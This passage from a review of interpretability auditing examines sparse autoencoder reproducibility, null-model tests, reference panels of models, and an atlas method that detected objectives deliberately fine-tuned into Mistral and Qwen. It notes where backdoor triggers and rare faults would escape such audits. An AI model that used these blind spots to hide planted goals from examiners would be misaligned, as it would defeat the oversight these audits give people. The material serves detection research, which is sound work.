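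They then fitted a rotation between two models on 6,000 words and used it to transfer the directions of 300 others. Steering a model towards "dog" should also raise the likelihood of "puppy" more than that of "carburetor". These side effects of a transferred direction correlated with those of the model's own direction at 0.78 in middle layers and 0.72 in late ones. The rotation did 92% as well as the best unrestricted linear map. A direction transferred between a language model and an image classifier that had never seen text had only 20% to 23% of the effect of the model's own.

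An examiner could use such a map the way radiologists use a template, carrying a "secrecy" direction from a well-studied model into a new one to know where to look. Murphy and Brostow tested single words in base models, so it is uncertain how well this would work for a tendency such as concealment. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity scores cannot settle what a representation is about when it could be about more than one thing. For example, a direction that responds both to lying and to reading about lies could transfer perfectly and still be just as ambiguous in the second model.

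Researchers can also infer little about mechanism from a shared arrangement. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen3-1.7B might both group obscure questions together, although Haiku tends to decline them and Qwen3-1.7B tends to guess. A high score would not show that either model is sound, because both measures average over the inputs that researchers choose. If one input in 1,024 lost all its usual neighbours, its own contribution to the overlap would fall by only 0.001. A backdoor that leaves activations unchanged until its trigger appears would not affect the scores unless the test set contained the trigger.

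Shuffled pairings give these measures a zero point. A normal range would require scores from many healthy models, using the same inputs, layers, value of k and data preparation. Shi and colleagues have come closest so far, by comparing four pairs of Pythia-410M models that differ only in their seed. The neighbour overlap within these pairs hardly changed as the test set grew from 256 to 16,384 inputs, while the typical overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. Versions of this small model with different seeds therefore agree even on fine detail, but four pairs are too few to show how much healthy versions vary.

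## How much of what is found comes from the method and not the model?

The tools researchers use to compare models can give different results for a single model, as Wang and colleagues found when they trained two sets of sparse autoencoders on one copy of Pythia-160M. A medical laboratory can measure this kind of variation by testing one blood sample twice. Interpretability researchers can measure it by training two sparse autoencoders on the same activations with different seeds.

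### Matching two dictionaries

The features in a dictionary have no fixed order, so feature 12 in one run has no connection with feature 12 in the next. Researchers compare the directions of the features instead, using cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Suppose the first run finds the invented "secrecy" feature from earlier, (0.8, 0, 0.6, 0), and a second run finds (0.96, 0, 0.28, 0). Their similarity is 0.94, above the usual threshold of 0.7 (an angle of about 46°), so most researchers would count them as the same feature. A match above this threshold is unlikely to be chance, because in a space of 768 dimensions even the closest of 32,768 random directions would typically have a similarity of only about 0.15 to a given feature.

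Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, use a stricter rule. An algorithm pairs the features of the two dictionaries one-to-one so that their average similarity is as high as possible. They run it once on the features' directions and once on the weights that detect the features. A feature counts as shared only if it gets the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

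Two sparse autoencoders trained on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, shared only 42% of their features. For Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of about 131,000 features, only 30% were shared. When nine autoencoders were trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary still had no match in any of the other eight. Some of the unmatched features had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well, but the feature it was paired with responded to stray characters inside longer words. A second run may therefore not find the same feature, even if its label is convincing.

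### Why the results range from 1% to 92%

Other groups report much less agreement or much more. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) studied three small language models before and after pruning, which sets some of a model's weights to zero. Two features counted as a match if each was the other's nearest neighbour and their similarity was at least 0.7. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) used the same threshold on a text-embedding model, which turns a whole passage into one list of numbers for tasks such as search.

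| Study | Model | Features in the dictionary | Training data | Matched between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borobia and colleagues | Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B | about 9,000 to 18,000 | 1.5 million tokens | 1.1% to 3.9% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 8 billion tokens | 42% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini Embedding 2 | 32,768 | 2 billion samples | 54.5% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini Embedding 2 | 4,096 | 2 billion samples | 87.0% |
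| Peng and colleagues | Gemini Embedding 2 | 512 | 2 billion samples | 91.8% |

The matching rule probably explains little of this spread, since Paulo and Belrose got almost the same share when they simply took each feature's nearest neighbour. The amount of training data seems to matter much more. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B on different amounts of text and compared each with one trained on 500 million tokens. The share of features that matched under the stricter rule rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 17% with 25 million and 29% with 50 million. Even the dictionary trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference, so good reconstruction doesn't show that the features are repeatable. Borobia and colleagues had only 1.5 million tokens, which they reused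 at least 27 times, so their very low figures may reflect undertrained dictionaries more than the models themselves.

The size of the dictionary matters too, and Peng and colleagues offer an explanation. Suppose that a model builds its activations from a fixed set of "atomic" features, numbered from the most common to the rarest. A dictionary with room for m features can't hold them all. Under certain assumptions about how atomic features combine, they prove that a well-trained dictionary will contain feature i if

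$$p_i \ge C\sum_{j>m}p_j$$

where p is the share of inputs in which a feature is active and C is a constant. The sum is the total frequency of all the features beyond the m most common. Common features pass this test easily, so two small dictionaries mostly agree. Larger dictionaries add rarer features, for which the theorem gives no guarantee. The experiments fit this account. About 73% of the features in a 4,096-feature dictionary had a match in every larger one, up to 131,072 features, and in the larger dictionaries the common features were the most likely to persist. Large dictionaries therefore seem to keep a repeatable core and add less repeatable features to it, at least for the two embedding models in the study.

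This variation would badly distort a comparison between models. At 54.5% agreement, nearly 15,000 of a dictionary's 32,768 features have no match in a second dictionary trained on the same model. A researcher who trained a separate dictionary on each of two identical models could easily report that many differences between them. A crosscoder avoids the matching step by training one shared dictionary on both models, but it produces artefacts of its own.

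Starting both dictionaries from the same seed can hide how much their features depend on it. When Borobia and colleagues compared dictionaries from an original model and a pruned one, up to 84% of the features matched, far more than between two seeds on a single model. They take this as evidence that the features survived pruning, but they used seed 0 as the reference for these comparisons. If both dictionaries started from the same random directions and training moved them only a little, many features would match regardless of what the models contained. This could also explain their most surprising result, that rare features survived pruning better than common ones (76% against 15% in one test), because training updates a rarely active feature less often. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar doubt about a study that matched features between layers of Gemma 2, because they learned that Google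 DeepMind had trained all the autoencoders in the public collection it used from one seed.

### What happens to the features that don't come back

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give a more hopeful account of the disagreement in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 sparse autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the seed, and measured how often each feature in one dictionary reappeared in the other 95. About 52% of the features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries. About 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%. More training helped only up to a point, and about 8% of the features were still unstable with 10 billion tokens.

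To find out how much the unstable features matter, the researchers deleted features from the reconstructed activations and fed the result back into GPT-2. They deleted four unstable features for every stable one because unstable features are active less often. Deleting the stable features still did far more damage, both to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. Many unstable features responded to fragments of spelling, such as words starting with "Tro", while some stable ones responded to reflexive pronouns or the phrase "so as to".

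The unstable features also occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and roughly the same dimensions in every run. This can happen when the same point has more than one exact description. On a map, one step north plus one step east leads to the same place as a single, longer step north-east. The seed may decide which description an autoencoder learns. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 80 features in general directions and 20 crowded into a single plane. The autoencoders found the 80 almost every time, while those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

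So an unmatched feature isn't necessarily noise, and two dictionaries that disagree on individual features may still describe the same part of the activation space. But the unstable features spread over roughly 60% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, so knowing that a missing feature lies there narrows the search very little. The deletion test also averages over ordinary text, so it could miss a feature that matters only when a backdoor's trigger appears, as could the similarity scores described earlier.

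Researchers can make dictionaries more repeatable. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several runs, kept those that reappeared most often and briefly trained the result. The new dictionary had far fewer unstable features and explained nearly as much of the variance. The older design that penalises strong features, like the one in Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries, had only 0.3% unstable features, but it explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for a design that keeps the 64 strongest features per token.

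### The dead salmon

A repeatable result can still be wrong, because a tool may make the same mistake every time. The best-known demonstration is a 2009 brain-imaging study in which Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. An analysis that was standard at the time found places in the salmon's brain where the signal significantly predicted the emotional situations. The analysis tested each place separately without correcting for the number of tests, so some places passed by chance.

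*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise with BERT, an older Google language model, using random weights. The researchers ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through it and averaged the activations over each sentence. In every layer, they found the directions along which these averages varied most and checked whether any correlated with a review being positive or negative. They deliberately did not correct for multiple tests, and some correlations were significant at the 5% level even though the network had not been trained. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the label from the activations, and it did better than chance on sentences it had not seen.

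Correcting for the number of tests should remove the correlations, but the probe's success has a different cause. A network with random weights scrambles its input in a consistent way, so "wonderful" and "awful" still produce different activations, and a probe can learn to tell them apart. The activations contain information about sentiment because the input words do, so the probe's success doesn't show that the network has learned to recognise sentiment.

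### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Sparse autoencoders have the same weakness. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) trained them on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several randomised versions of each model. One version replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals. Another kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens when they enter the model, and randomised the rest. A third used the model's actual weights from before training. As a control, the study gave the trained model fresh random noise in place of every token, so a repeated word produced a different input each time.

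An AI model then wrote labels for 100 features from each autoencoder, and the researchers checked how well each label identified the tokens that activated the feature. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. A high score therefore shows that the label fits the feature, but not that the network learned anything. The scores separated trained from random networks better in the smallest models.

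Features in random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, whereas those in trained networks responded to a wider variety of tokens in later layers. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, a much smaller share of features recurred across training runs, although the labels could still score highly. An examiner who finds an alarming feature can therefore learn more by training a second autoencoder to see whether the feature recurs than by looking for a better label.

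In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model unchanged and randomised parts of the autoencoder. In one version, they fixed every feature's direction at random, and in another they fixed the weights that detect features, also at random. In a third, they let the directions move but kept each one at a similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. These restricted autoencoders did almost as well as fully trained ones on standard tests. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 for how well labels fit, 0.69 against 0.72 for picking out known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for changing one attribute of a subject without disturbing others.

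The restricted autoencoders were not completely random, since the rest of each one still learned from the data and could use any of 73,728 random directions. The results are therefore stronger evidence against the scores than against the features. In a second experiment, Korznikov and colleagues tested the features more directly, using artificial activations made from 3,200 known features, some common and some very rare. Three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7% to 9% of these features, almost all common ones, while explaining about 71% of the variance. The fourth recovered 43%. A search for a rare fault could easily miss it even with a dictionary that reconstructs activations well.

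### A test against null models

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a general safeguard. Instead of asking whether a result is better than guessing, researchers ask whether it is better than the same method achieves on null models, which lack the thing they are looking for. The test has four steps:

1. Choose a number T that measures the strength of the finding, such as a probe's accuracy, and compute it for the real model.
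2. Build B null models, for example by giving the same network new random weights B times.
3. Rerun the whole method on each null model, including any training, and compute T again.
4. Count how many null models score at least as high as the real one, and compute

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{\,T_{\text{null}}\ge T_{\text{real}}\,\}}{B+1}$$

The added 1 counts the real model as one more draw. If the real model were no different from the null models, its score would be equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 scores. With 20 null models, p is 1/21 (0.048) if none of them scores at least as high as the real model, and 4/21 (0.19) if three do.

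Testing every feature in a dictionary raises the problem of multiple tests again. With 65,536 features, each one would have to be compared with about 1.3 million null models to pass a standard correction. Using the highest score in the whole dictionary as T requires far fewer null models, because there is only one test. Even then, Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one processor to train each autoencoder, so training 20 null models would take ten days.

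Researchers can build null models in several ways, and each suits a different question:

| Null model | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Same design, all weights random | Does the finding depend on training at all? |
| Random weights, trained embeddings kept | Does it go beyond what the embeddings already contain? |
| One block of layers made random | Does it depend on what that block learned? |
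| Activations randomly rotated | Is it tied to particular neurons, or would any mixture of them do? |
| Labels shuffled | Would the method find as much for meaningless labels? |
| Partly trained model | Does the finding need the full course of training? |
| Random noise in place of tokens | Does the method report structure when the input has none? |
| Parts of the autoencoder fixed at random | Does a score depend on what the autoencoder learned? |

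The test weakened some familiar findings but not others. The researchers trained probes for sentiment on the real BERT and on 100 versions with random weights. Probes on every layer of the real model did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random versions. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better. The researchers also probed Pythia-160M for the latitude and longitude of places, and compared it with null models that kept the trained embeddings but had random layers. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Passing them through random layers lowered this to about 38%, while the trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones. So Pythia learns something about geography beyond what its embeddings contain, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

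The sentiment result doesn't prove that BERT learned nothing about sentiment, since a different probe or more sentences might reveal a difference. The choice of null model also affects how hard the test is. Heap and colleagues found that networks given random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained weights resembled the trained model more closely than the network with its own starting weights did, so using only the starting weights would have made the test easier.

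A null model also can't show which of several explanations is correct. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a network in which two parts, A and B, each copy an input that is either 0 or 1. The output is 1 if either part is 1. If either part is switched off, the other still produces every correct answer, so two examiners could report different circuits in identical networks. Setting A to 1 while the input is 0 changes the output to 1, which shows that B isn't the only part that matters. In a large model, researchers don't know in advance which interventions will distinguish between the explanations.

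### Null models and reference populations

A BERT with random weights can serve as a control, as the dead salmon did in the fMRI study, but it doesn't show what is normal for a trained BERT. Comparing a trained model with null models can show that a finding reflects something the model learned. To show that the finding is unusual, researchers need a reference population of other trained models.

Suppose a "deception" feature in a new model scores higher than anything in 100 random networks. The p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01, so the examiner can be fairly confident that training produced the feature. But other trained models might all pass the same test. To tell whether the feature is unusual, the examiner would still have to measure it in those models and find out how much the measurement varies when the method is repeated on one model. If the feature is active on 3% of tokens in the new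 model and on 1% to 2% in ten others, it looks unusual. But if three more autoencoders trained on the new model give 1%, 2% and 3%, the whole difference could come from the autoencoder.

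## Can one model, or a small panel of models, serve as the standard?

A large reference population of trained models would be slow and costly to assemble, so researchers have tried to use the few models they already know well. In *Model Medicine*, Jeong (2026) began with one model. Jeong, who has a medical degree and works in computer science, wants to organise the study of AI models along medical lines, with scans, diagnoses and case reports.

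Jeong's earlier experiments, in which 720 AI agents tried to survive in a simulated world with scarce resources, showed the need for a baseline. They measured how the models behind the agents differed from one another, but not how much healthy models differ. Jeong calls this gap "the absence of normal" and writes that without a definition of normal, "every observation is equally remarkable and none is diagnostic". The gap had already led Jeong to misdiagnose one model, Mistral 7B. Its agents survived 95% of the time as citizens but only 15% as merchants, and Jeong first classified this sensitivity to role as a disorder. Jeong later compared it to an irregular heartbeat on a treadmill, which can be a harmless trait that appears only under extreme strain.

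### Three models, each odd by another's standard

Jeong's diagnostic software, Neural MRI, combines five existing kinds of measurement and names each after a type of brain scan. Jeong chose Gemma-2-2B as the healthy baseline and scanned it with the prompt "The capital of France is":

| Scan | What it examines | Result for Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Number and layout of layers and attention heads | Normal |
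| T2 | Statistics of the weights | Warning |
| fMRI | Activity in each layer during the prompt | Normal |
| DTI | How much the output depends on each part | Notable |
| FLAIR | Anomalies, such as unusually scattered attention | Notable |

The software flagged three of the five readings on the model that was meant to define health, one as a warning and two as notable. Jeong says the warning is expected for this design and the two notable readings are within the expected variation for a model of this size. But the same paper acknowledges that nobody has established normal ranges, so these expectations can't be based on them.

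The next comparison added two models of similar size, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B, and used prompts for factual recall, logical reasoning and creative writing. Gemma's activity was spread evenly across its layers. Llama's was nearly all in the first two MLPs, and Qwen's peaked early but stayed fairly high in the middle layers. Llama's output depended mainly on MLPs and Qwen's on attention, while Gemma's depended roughly equally on both. The choice of standard determines whether Llama looks pathologically concentrated or Gemma looks wastefully diffuse, which Jeong calls the baseline bias problem. Some of the contrast may come from the measurement, since a few massive activations, which are normal in many models, could make one layer look much more active than the rest.

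Jeong proposes describing models along dimensions, such as how concentrated their activity is and whether MLPs or attention dominate, instead of calling them normal or abnormal. A reading would count as a possible fault only in comparison with the same model in another state or with a well-defined population from the same family. These dimensions are useful for description, but judging whether a value is abnormal still requires a reference for comparison, just as paediatricians need a growth chart to judge a child's height.

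To compare Gemma with itself, Jeong disturbed ten of its parts in three ways each, by setting a part's output to zero, doubling it or replacing it with its average. None of the 30 disturbances changed the most likely next word, which Jeong takes as a sign of robustness. That word was "a" rather than "Paris", though "a" is also a legitimate way to continue the sentence. A version of Gemma trained to follow instructions did answer "Paris", but 8 of 24 disturbances changed its answer, and Jeong describes the training as a degradation. By this standard, the version that names the capital of France is less healthy, because the test measures only whether an answer is stable.

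Three small models and a few prompts are enough to show that a single baseline is arbitrary, but not to supply a better one. Jeong's follow-up, *MTI* (2026), takes a first step towards a population baseline, though for behaviour rather than internals. It profiles ten models from six organisations, with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, and offers the results as a baseline for later diagnosis. In one test, a simulated user argued against a model's stated opinion for five turns. The share of opinions that a model abandoned ranged from 0% to 100%, so no model could fall outside a reference range taken from these results.

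### One map for many models

A single reference can still be useful as a map. *Atlas-Alignment* (Puri, Berend and colleagues, 2025) proposes carefully labelling one atlas of concepts and aligning each new model to it, using texts that both have processed. Researchers then don't have to find and label features again for every release. The Talairach coordinates, based on a single brain, also worked as a convention.

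Shared labels do not guarantee shared functions. *SharedSAE*, the single dictionary for several language models, gives each feature one description for all models. Among features with a clear description in at least one model, the description usually fitted the others well, but scores for how the features affect a model's output correlated at only 0.48 between models. A feature labelled "harmful requests" might therefore respond to the same texts in two models but affect their output differently.

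### How the reference feature atlas works

In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, Wu and Che (2026) train one dictionary on a reference panel of several models and attach a new model to it. They then examine whatever the dictionary cannot reproduce in the new model, to find what the atlas does not cover.

The first step is to run the same text through all k panel models. A shared encoder E reads their activations together and produces a single list of feature strengths z. Only the largest strengths are kept, and the rest become zero. Each model i then has its own decoder Dᵢ, which turns the list back into that model's activation:

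$$z = E(h_1,\dots,h_k),\qquad \hat h_i = D_i\,z$$

Here hᵢ is the real activation and ĥᵢ the rebuilt one. Feature 500, for instance, has the same strength for the whole panel on a given token, but each decoder holds a different direction for it. Training adjusts the encoder and all the decoders to minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{\lVert h_i-D_i z\rVert^2}{\lVert h_i-\bar h_i\rVert^2}$$

where h̄ᵢ is the model's average activation. Each fraction is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), the share of the variation in a model's activations that the reconstruction misses. A perfect reconstruction scores 0, and simply guessing the average every time scores 1. Dividing by each model's own variation prevents a model with very large activations from dominating the training.

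Wu and Che then freeze the atlas. To attach a new model, they run it and the panel on the same neutral text and fit one linear decoder D* that predicts the new model's activation h* from the panel's feature strengths. The fit is a form of linear regression and needs little data. D* has a direction for every feature in the atlas, and its length indicates how strongly the new model supports that feature.

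The remainder is

$$r = h_* - D_* z$$

and Wu and Che train a second, separate sparse autoencoder on it. Suppose, as an invented example, that the atlas has a single feature, "desserts", and the new model's activations have two numbers. On three neutral texts, the panel gives desserts a strength of 1, 2 and 3, while the new model's activations are (2, 0), (4, 0) and (6, 0). The fitted direction is therefore (2, 0). On a later text, desserts again has a strength of 3, but the new model's activation is (6, 3). The atlas predicts (6, 0), which leaves a remainder of (0, 3). If the same remainder appears whenever the model recommends a certain brand of mousse, the second dictionary can learn it as a feature.

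Wu and Che don't treat such features as automatically unsafe, but they recommend reviewing them first if the panel consists of carefully vetted models. Weak support for a safety-related feature could also point to a missing safeguard. In their first atlas, a feature labelled as phishing, secret tracking and other deceptive requests has a support of 0.74 in OLMo, 0.59 in Llama, 0.49 in Mistral, 0.46 in Gemma and 0.13 in Qwen, on a logarithmic scale. But Qwen's support for a feature about robots and futuristic machines is almost as low, at 0.14, while the other four models are again between 0.46 and 0.73. The low value for deception may therefore reflect a general difference in how the atlas fits Qwen rather than a missing safeguard.

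### Attaching Mistral and Qwen

The study used five open, instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and OLMo-2-7B. Wu and Che trained two atlases, each with 65,536 features, on activations from 60% of the way through the models. Atlas A left out Mistral and Atlas B left out Qwen, so that these two could stand in for new models.

To see how much a reconstruction loses, they put the rebuilt activation into the model in place of the real one and compared the predictions for the next token. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the change:

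$$\text{KL}=\sum_{w}p(w)\,\log\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$$

Here p(w) is the original probability of token w and q(w) is its probability after the replacement. Identical predictions give a KL of 0. Panel members scored between 0.17 and 0.44. As newcomers, Mistral scored 0.43, within that range, and Qwen scored 1.25, above it. If a model had originally given two words a probability of 50% each, a KL of 0.43 would mean that the replacement had shifted them to 88% and 12%, and a KL of 1.25 would mean 98% and 2%.

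Qwen had scored only about 0.18 as a panel member in Atlas A. Wu and Che conclude that the atlas can represent Qwen perfectly well, and that the jump measures how much of Qwen lies outside the other four models. Their other measures make the contrast with Mistral less clear:

| | FVU as a panel member | FVU when left out | Added prediction error as a panel member | Added prediction error when left out |
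|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| Qwen | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.05 | 1.04 |

Leaving a model out of the panel raised its FVU by 0.24 for Mistral and 0.20 for Qwen, so by this measure Qwen was no more unusual than Mistral. Qwen stands out only in the effect on predictions. Massive activations might explain part of that difference. Wu and Che found them the hardest to reconstruct, notably in Qwen, and a small error in a few essential values can badly damage a model's output. If so, some of the difference comes from something that many healthy models have.

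When a model joins the panel, the dictionary also learns from it, and the encoder can use its activations. When Qwen was left out, the atlas had to predict its activations entirely from those of four other models. *SharedSAE* suggests that giving the encoder access to a model's own activations matters a good deal. It attached new models to a frozen dictionary, either with only a new decoder, as in the atlas, or with a new encoder as well, and compared the variance explained with that of a sparse autoencoder trained on the new model alone. For Gemma 3, the decoder alone achieved 80% of that level, and adding an encoder raised it to 98%. For Qwen3.5-2B, the figures were 88% and 97%. These were small base models run on English text, and an encoder gives a new model more freedom to fit. Still, a poor fit with a decoder alone can come from the method of attachment as well as from the model.

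A different method makes a different model the outlier. *One Adapter Pair per Model* tested which models were compatible with Llama-3.2-3B before building the shared space described earlier. The test fitted a linear map from each candidate's activations to Llama's and measured how often the map picked out the right text among 4,096. Four candidates succeeded on 98.6% to 99.6% of texts, and five, including Mistral-7B, on only 0.1% to 4.7%. Using a Qwen model as the reference gave the same division. Qwen2.5-7B, the misfit in Atlas B, later joined the shared space with perfect retrieval.

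This screening also weakens the evidence for a common set of features. The models that shared most of their active features in that study had all passed the screen, which more than half of the candidates failed.

### Finding planted objectives

Wu and Che also tested whether the second dictionary could reveal a fault they had planted. They fine-tuned Mistral and Qwen to promote a fictional dessert brand called Lunaria Mousse, to argue for the ancient theory that planets move on epicycles, or to bring up the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights. Each altered model showed its trained behavior on the relevant prompts and behaved normally on the control prompts.

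For each altered model, they fitted a new decoder on neutral text, collected transcripts with and without the objective, and trained a second dictionary of 4,096 features on the remainders. They ranked these features by how much more active each was when the model pursued its objective. A feature for the planted objective came first in all six runs, three on Mistral and three on Qwen. For the dessert brand, the feature responded to phrases such as "signature mousse cakes".

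Wu and Che compared this with two other methods, on Mistral only. In an ordinary sparse autoencoder trained on the altered model, the best matching feature ranked 12th on average, and in a crosscoder trained on the altered model and Llama, it ranked 9th. They attribute the advantage to the atlas, which absorbs general vocabulary and stock assistant phrases, so that these don't take up places in the second dictionary that could go to the planted objective.

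Another possible explanation is the difference in training data. The second dictionary learned from transcripts in which the model pursued its objective. For Lunaria Mousse on Mistral, these transcripts supplied 9,991 of the 17,056 token positions. The rival dictionaries had the same 4,096 features to describe 400 million tokens of text, which would make them much less likely to learn a feature for one dessert. To separate the two explanations, researchers could train an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the same transcripts without subtracting the atlas.

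The features from the other two methods also distinguished the two kinds of transcript at least as well. The median feature among each method's six best was more active on the objective transcripts than on the controls, by a factor of 8.5 for the atlas, 9.7 for the ordinary autoencoder and 10.7 for the crosscoder. The atlas method was better at ranking the right feature first, but that ranking requires transcripts of the hidden behaviour, which an examiner wouldn't normally have for an unknown fault.

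Wu and Che then suppressed the top six features while the models generated text. At full strength, this lowered the rate of planted behaviour from 100% to zero, which is good evidence that the features help produce it. On the control prompts, the behaviour was absent both before and after suppression. Wu and Che caution that such strong interventions can make answers generic.

The unaltered models are more relevant to a baseline. When Wu and Che trained second dictionaries on ordinary web text, Mistral's had 2,939 active features and Qwen's had 6,723. Qwen's dictionary was trained on more than twice as many distinct tokens, which may account for some of the difference. Both models are widely used, and even unaltered, each had thousands of features that count as outside the panel.

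### Political framing in Qwen

To see what these remainders contained, Wu and Che compared 96 transcripts on political subjects with 96 neutral ones. In Qwen, the features that stood out concerned emergency powers, suspending the media during unrest, and law-and-order arguments that gave little weight to individual rights. They collected prompts on which Qwen always refused to discuss politics, and others on which it always justified its answers by appealing to public order. Suppressing the features lowered refusals from 100% to 64% and public-order answers from 100% to 42%. Answers about mathematics, code, recipes and the weather hardly changed.

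The features therefore seem to influence how Qwen writes about politics. It is harder to say whether this makes Qwen unusual, because the search for unusual political features also found some in the remainder of Mistral, the other newcomer. Those features concerned denying protest permits, justifying surveillance as a defence against terrorism, and using sanctions as diplomatic pressure.

Wu and Che describe the finding as relative to their panel and prompts, not as a judgement on Qwen itself. The four other models were all trained in the West. If the panel had included models closer to Qwen, the same features might have been part of the shared atlas and no longer stood out. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared a newer Qwen model with Llama-3.1-8B and found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party only in Qwen, and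 one for American exceptionalism only in Llama. Llama could therefore look like the politically unusual model when compared with a panel of Chinese models.

### What "15 sigma" measures

Wu and Che report that Qwen's KL of 1.25 is more than 15 standard deviations above its value as a panel member. The standard deviation comes from three trainings of the atlas with different seeds, so the gap would almost certainly appear again if they trained the atlas a fourth time. It doesn't measure how much models differ from each other, so the result doesn't show how unusual Qwen is among models.

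A bathroom scale gives the same kind of result. Suppose one person weighs 70 kg, another weighs 90 kg, and repeated weighings of the same person have a standard deviation of about 0.1 kg. The two weights are about 200 standard deviations apart, so they clearly differ, but judging whether 90 kg is unusual requires knowing how much weight varies among people.

The study contains almost no information about the corresponding spread among models. The panel members' scores aren't a fair comparison, because the atlas was trained on those models and the encoder takes their activations as input. Mistral is the only other newcomer. With two values, each is always 0.71 standard deviations from their average, however far apart they are, so no calculation can show that either is an outlier. Wu and Che could improve on this by training three more atlases, each leaving out another of the five models, but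 they would still have only five values.

Some independent evidence makes it more likely that Qwen is the unusual one among these five models. Wu and Che used cosine similarity to compare how strongly the models support each feature in the atlas. As a newcomer, Mistral had an average similarity of 0.71 to its panel, while Qwen had only 0.34. Even as a panel member, Qwen resembled the attached models less (0.66 to 0.79) than Llama, Gemma and OLMo did (0.74 to 0.89). How often a model like Qwen would turn up among all healthy models is a separate question that depends on the size of the panel.

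### How many models a panel needs

Suppose that researchers measure some quantity in n healthy models and flag any new model that falls outside the range they observed. Assume that the new model is equally healthy and comes from the same population. Then all n + 1 models are alike as far as chance is concerned, and each is equally likely to have the highest value. The new model has the highest value with probability 1/(n + 1), and the lowest with the same probability. Its chance of falling outside the range is therefore

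$$\frac{2}{n+1}$$

The calculation makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. The last column below applies it to each of the 65,536 features in an atlas, for instance to how strongly a model supports them:

| Healthy models in the panel | Chance that a healthy newcomer falls outside their range | Average number of features outside their range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 65,536 |
| 3 | 50% | 32,768 |
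| 4 | 40% | 26,214 |
| 10 | 18% | 11,916 |
| 19 | 10% | 6,554 |
| 39 | 5% | 3,277 |

A single reference model gives no range, so every other model differs from it, which is the baseline bias problem in numerical form. With four reference models, as in each of Wu and Che's atlases, two in five healthy new models would fall outside the range on any one measurement and look abnormal. If only high values count as a warning, as with KL, one in five would still be falsely flagged.

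Researchers need 39 models to bring the share of healthy models that fall outside the range down to 5%, the rate that medicine accepts for a reference interval. That 5% is an average over possible panels, and any one panel may happen to consist of very similar models. With four models, there is a 31% chance that the range excludes more than half of all healthy models. With 39, there is still about a 9% chance that it excludes more than a tenth. Medicine sets its minimum of 120 people because of the same concern about uncertain limits.

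A larger panel doesn't remove the problem of testing many features at once, because it would take 131,071 models to reduce the average number of features outside the range to one. Wu and Che also point out that a fault shared by every panel member would still look normal.

In practice, a panel of 39 models may be equivalent to a much smaller one, because the calculation assumes independent draws from one population, and many models are larger or smaller versions of each other with similar training data. *One Adapter Pair per Model* connected 15 models to its shared space. If those 15 were independent, the chance of a false alarm would be 12.5%, but they come from only five families. If models in a family were so alike that each family counted as one model, the chance would be 33%. New models may also use designs that did not exist when researchers chose the panel, which makes a healthy new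 model even more likely to fall outside the range.

The same study shows why a panel would have to take size into account. After passing through the shared space and back, activations from Qwen3-1.7B kept 98% of their variance, those from Qwen3-8B kept 73% and those from Qwen3-14B kept 59%. Some loss is expected, because larger models tend to have more numbers in each activation and the shared space has room for only 3,072. Compared with a panel of small models, the largest Qwen would look faulty just because it is large. Separate ranges for small, medium and large models would require 39 models of each size, or 117 in total. Researchers might need fewer if they fitted a smooth curve across sizes, as the brain charts do across ages, but they would have to assume that healthy models change gradually with size.

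## Can a test be calibrated on networks known to be sound or faulty?

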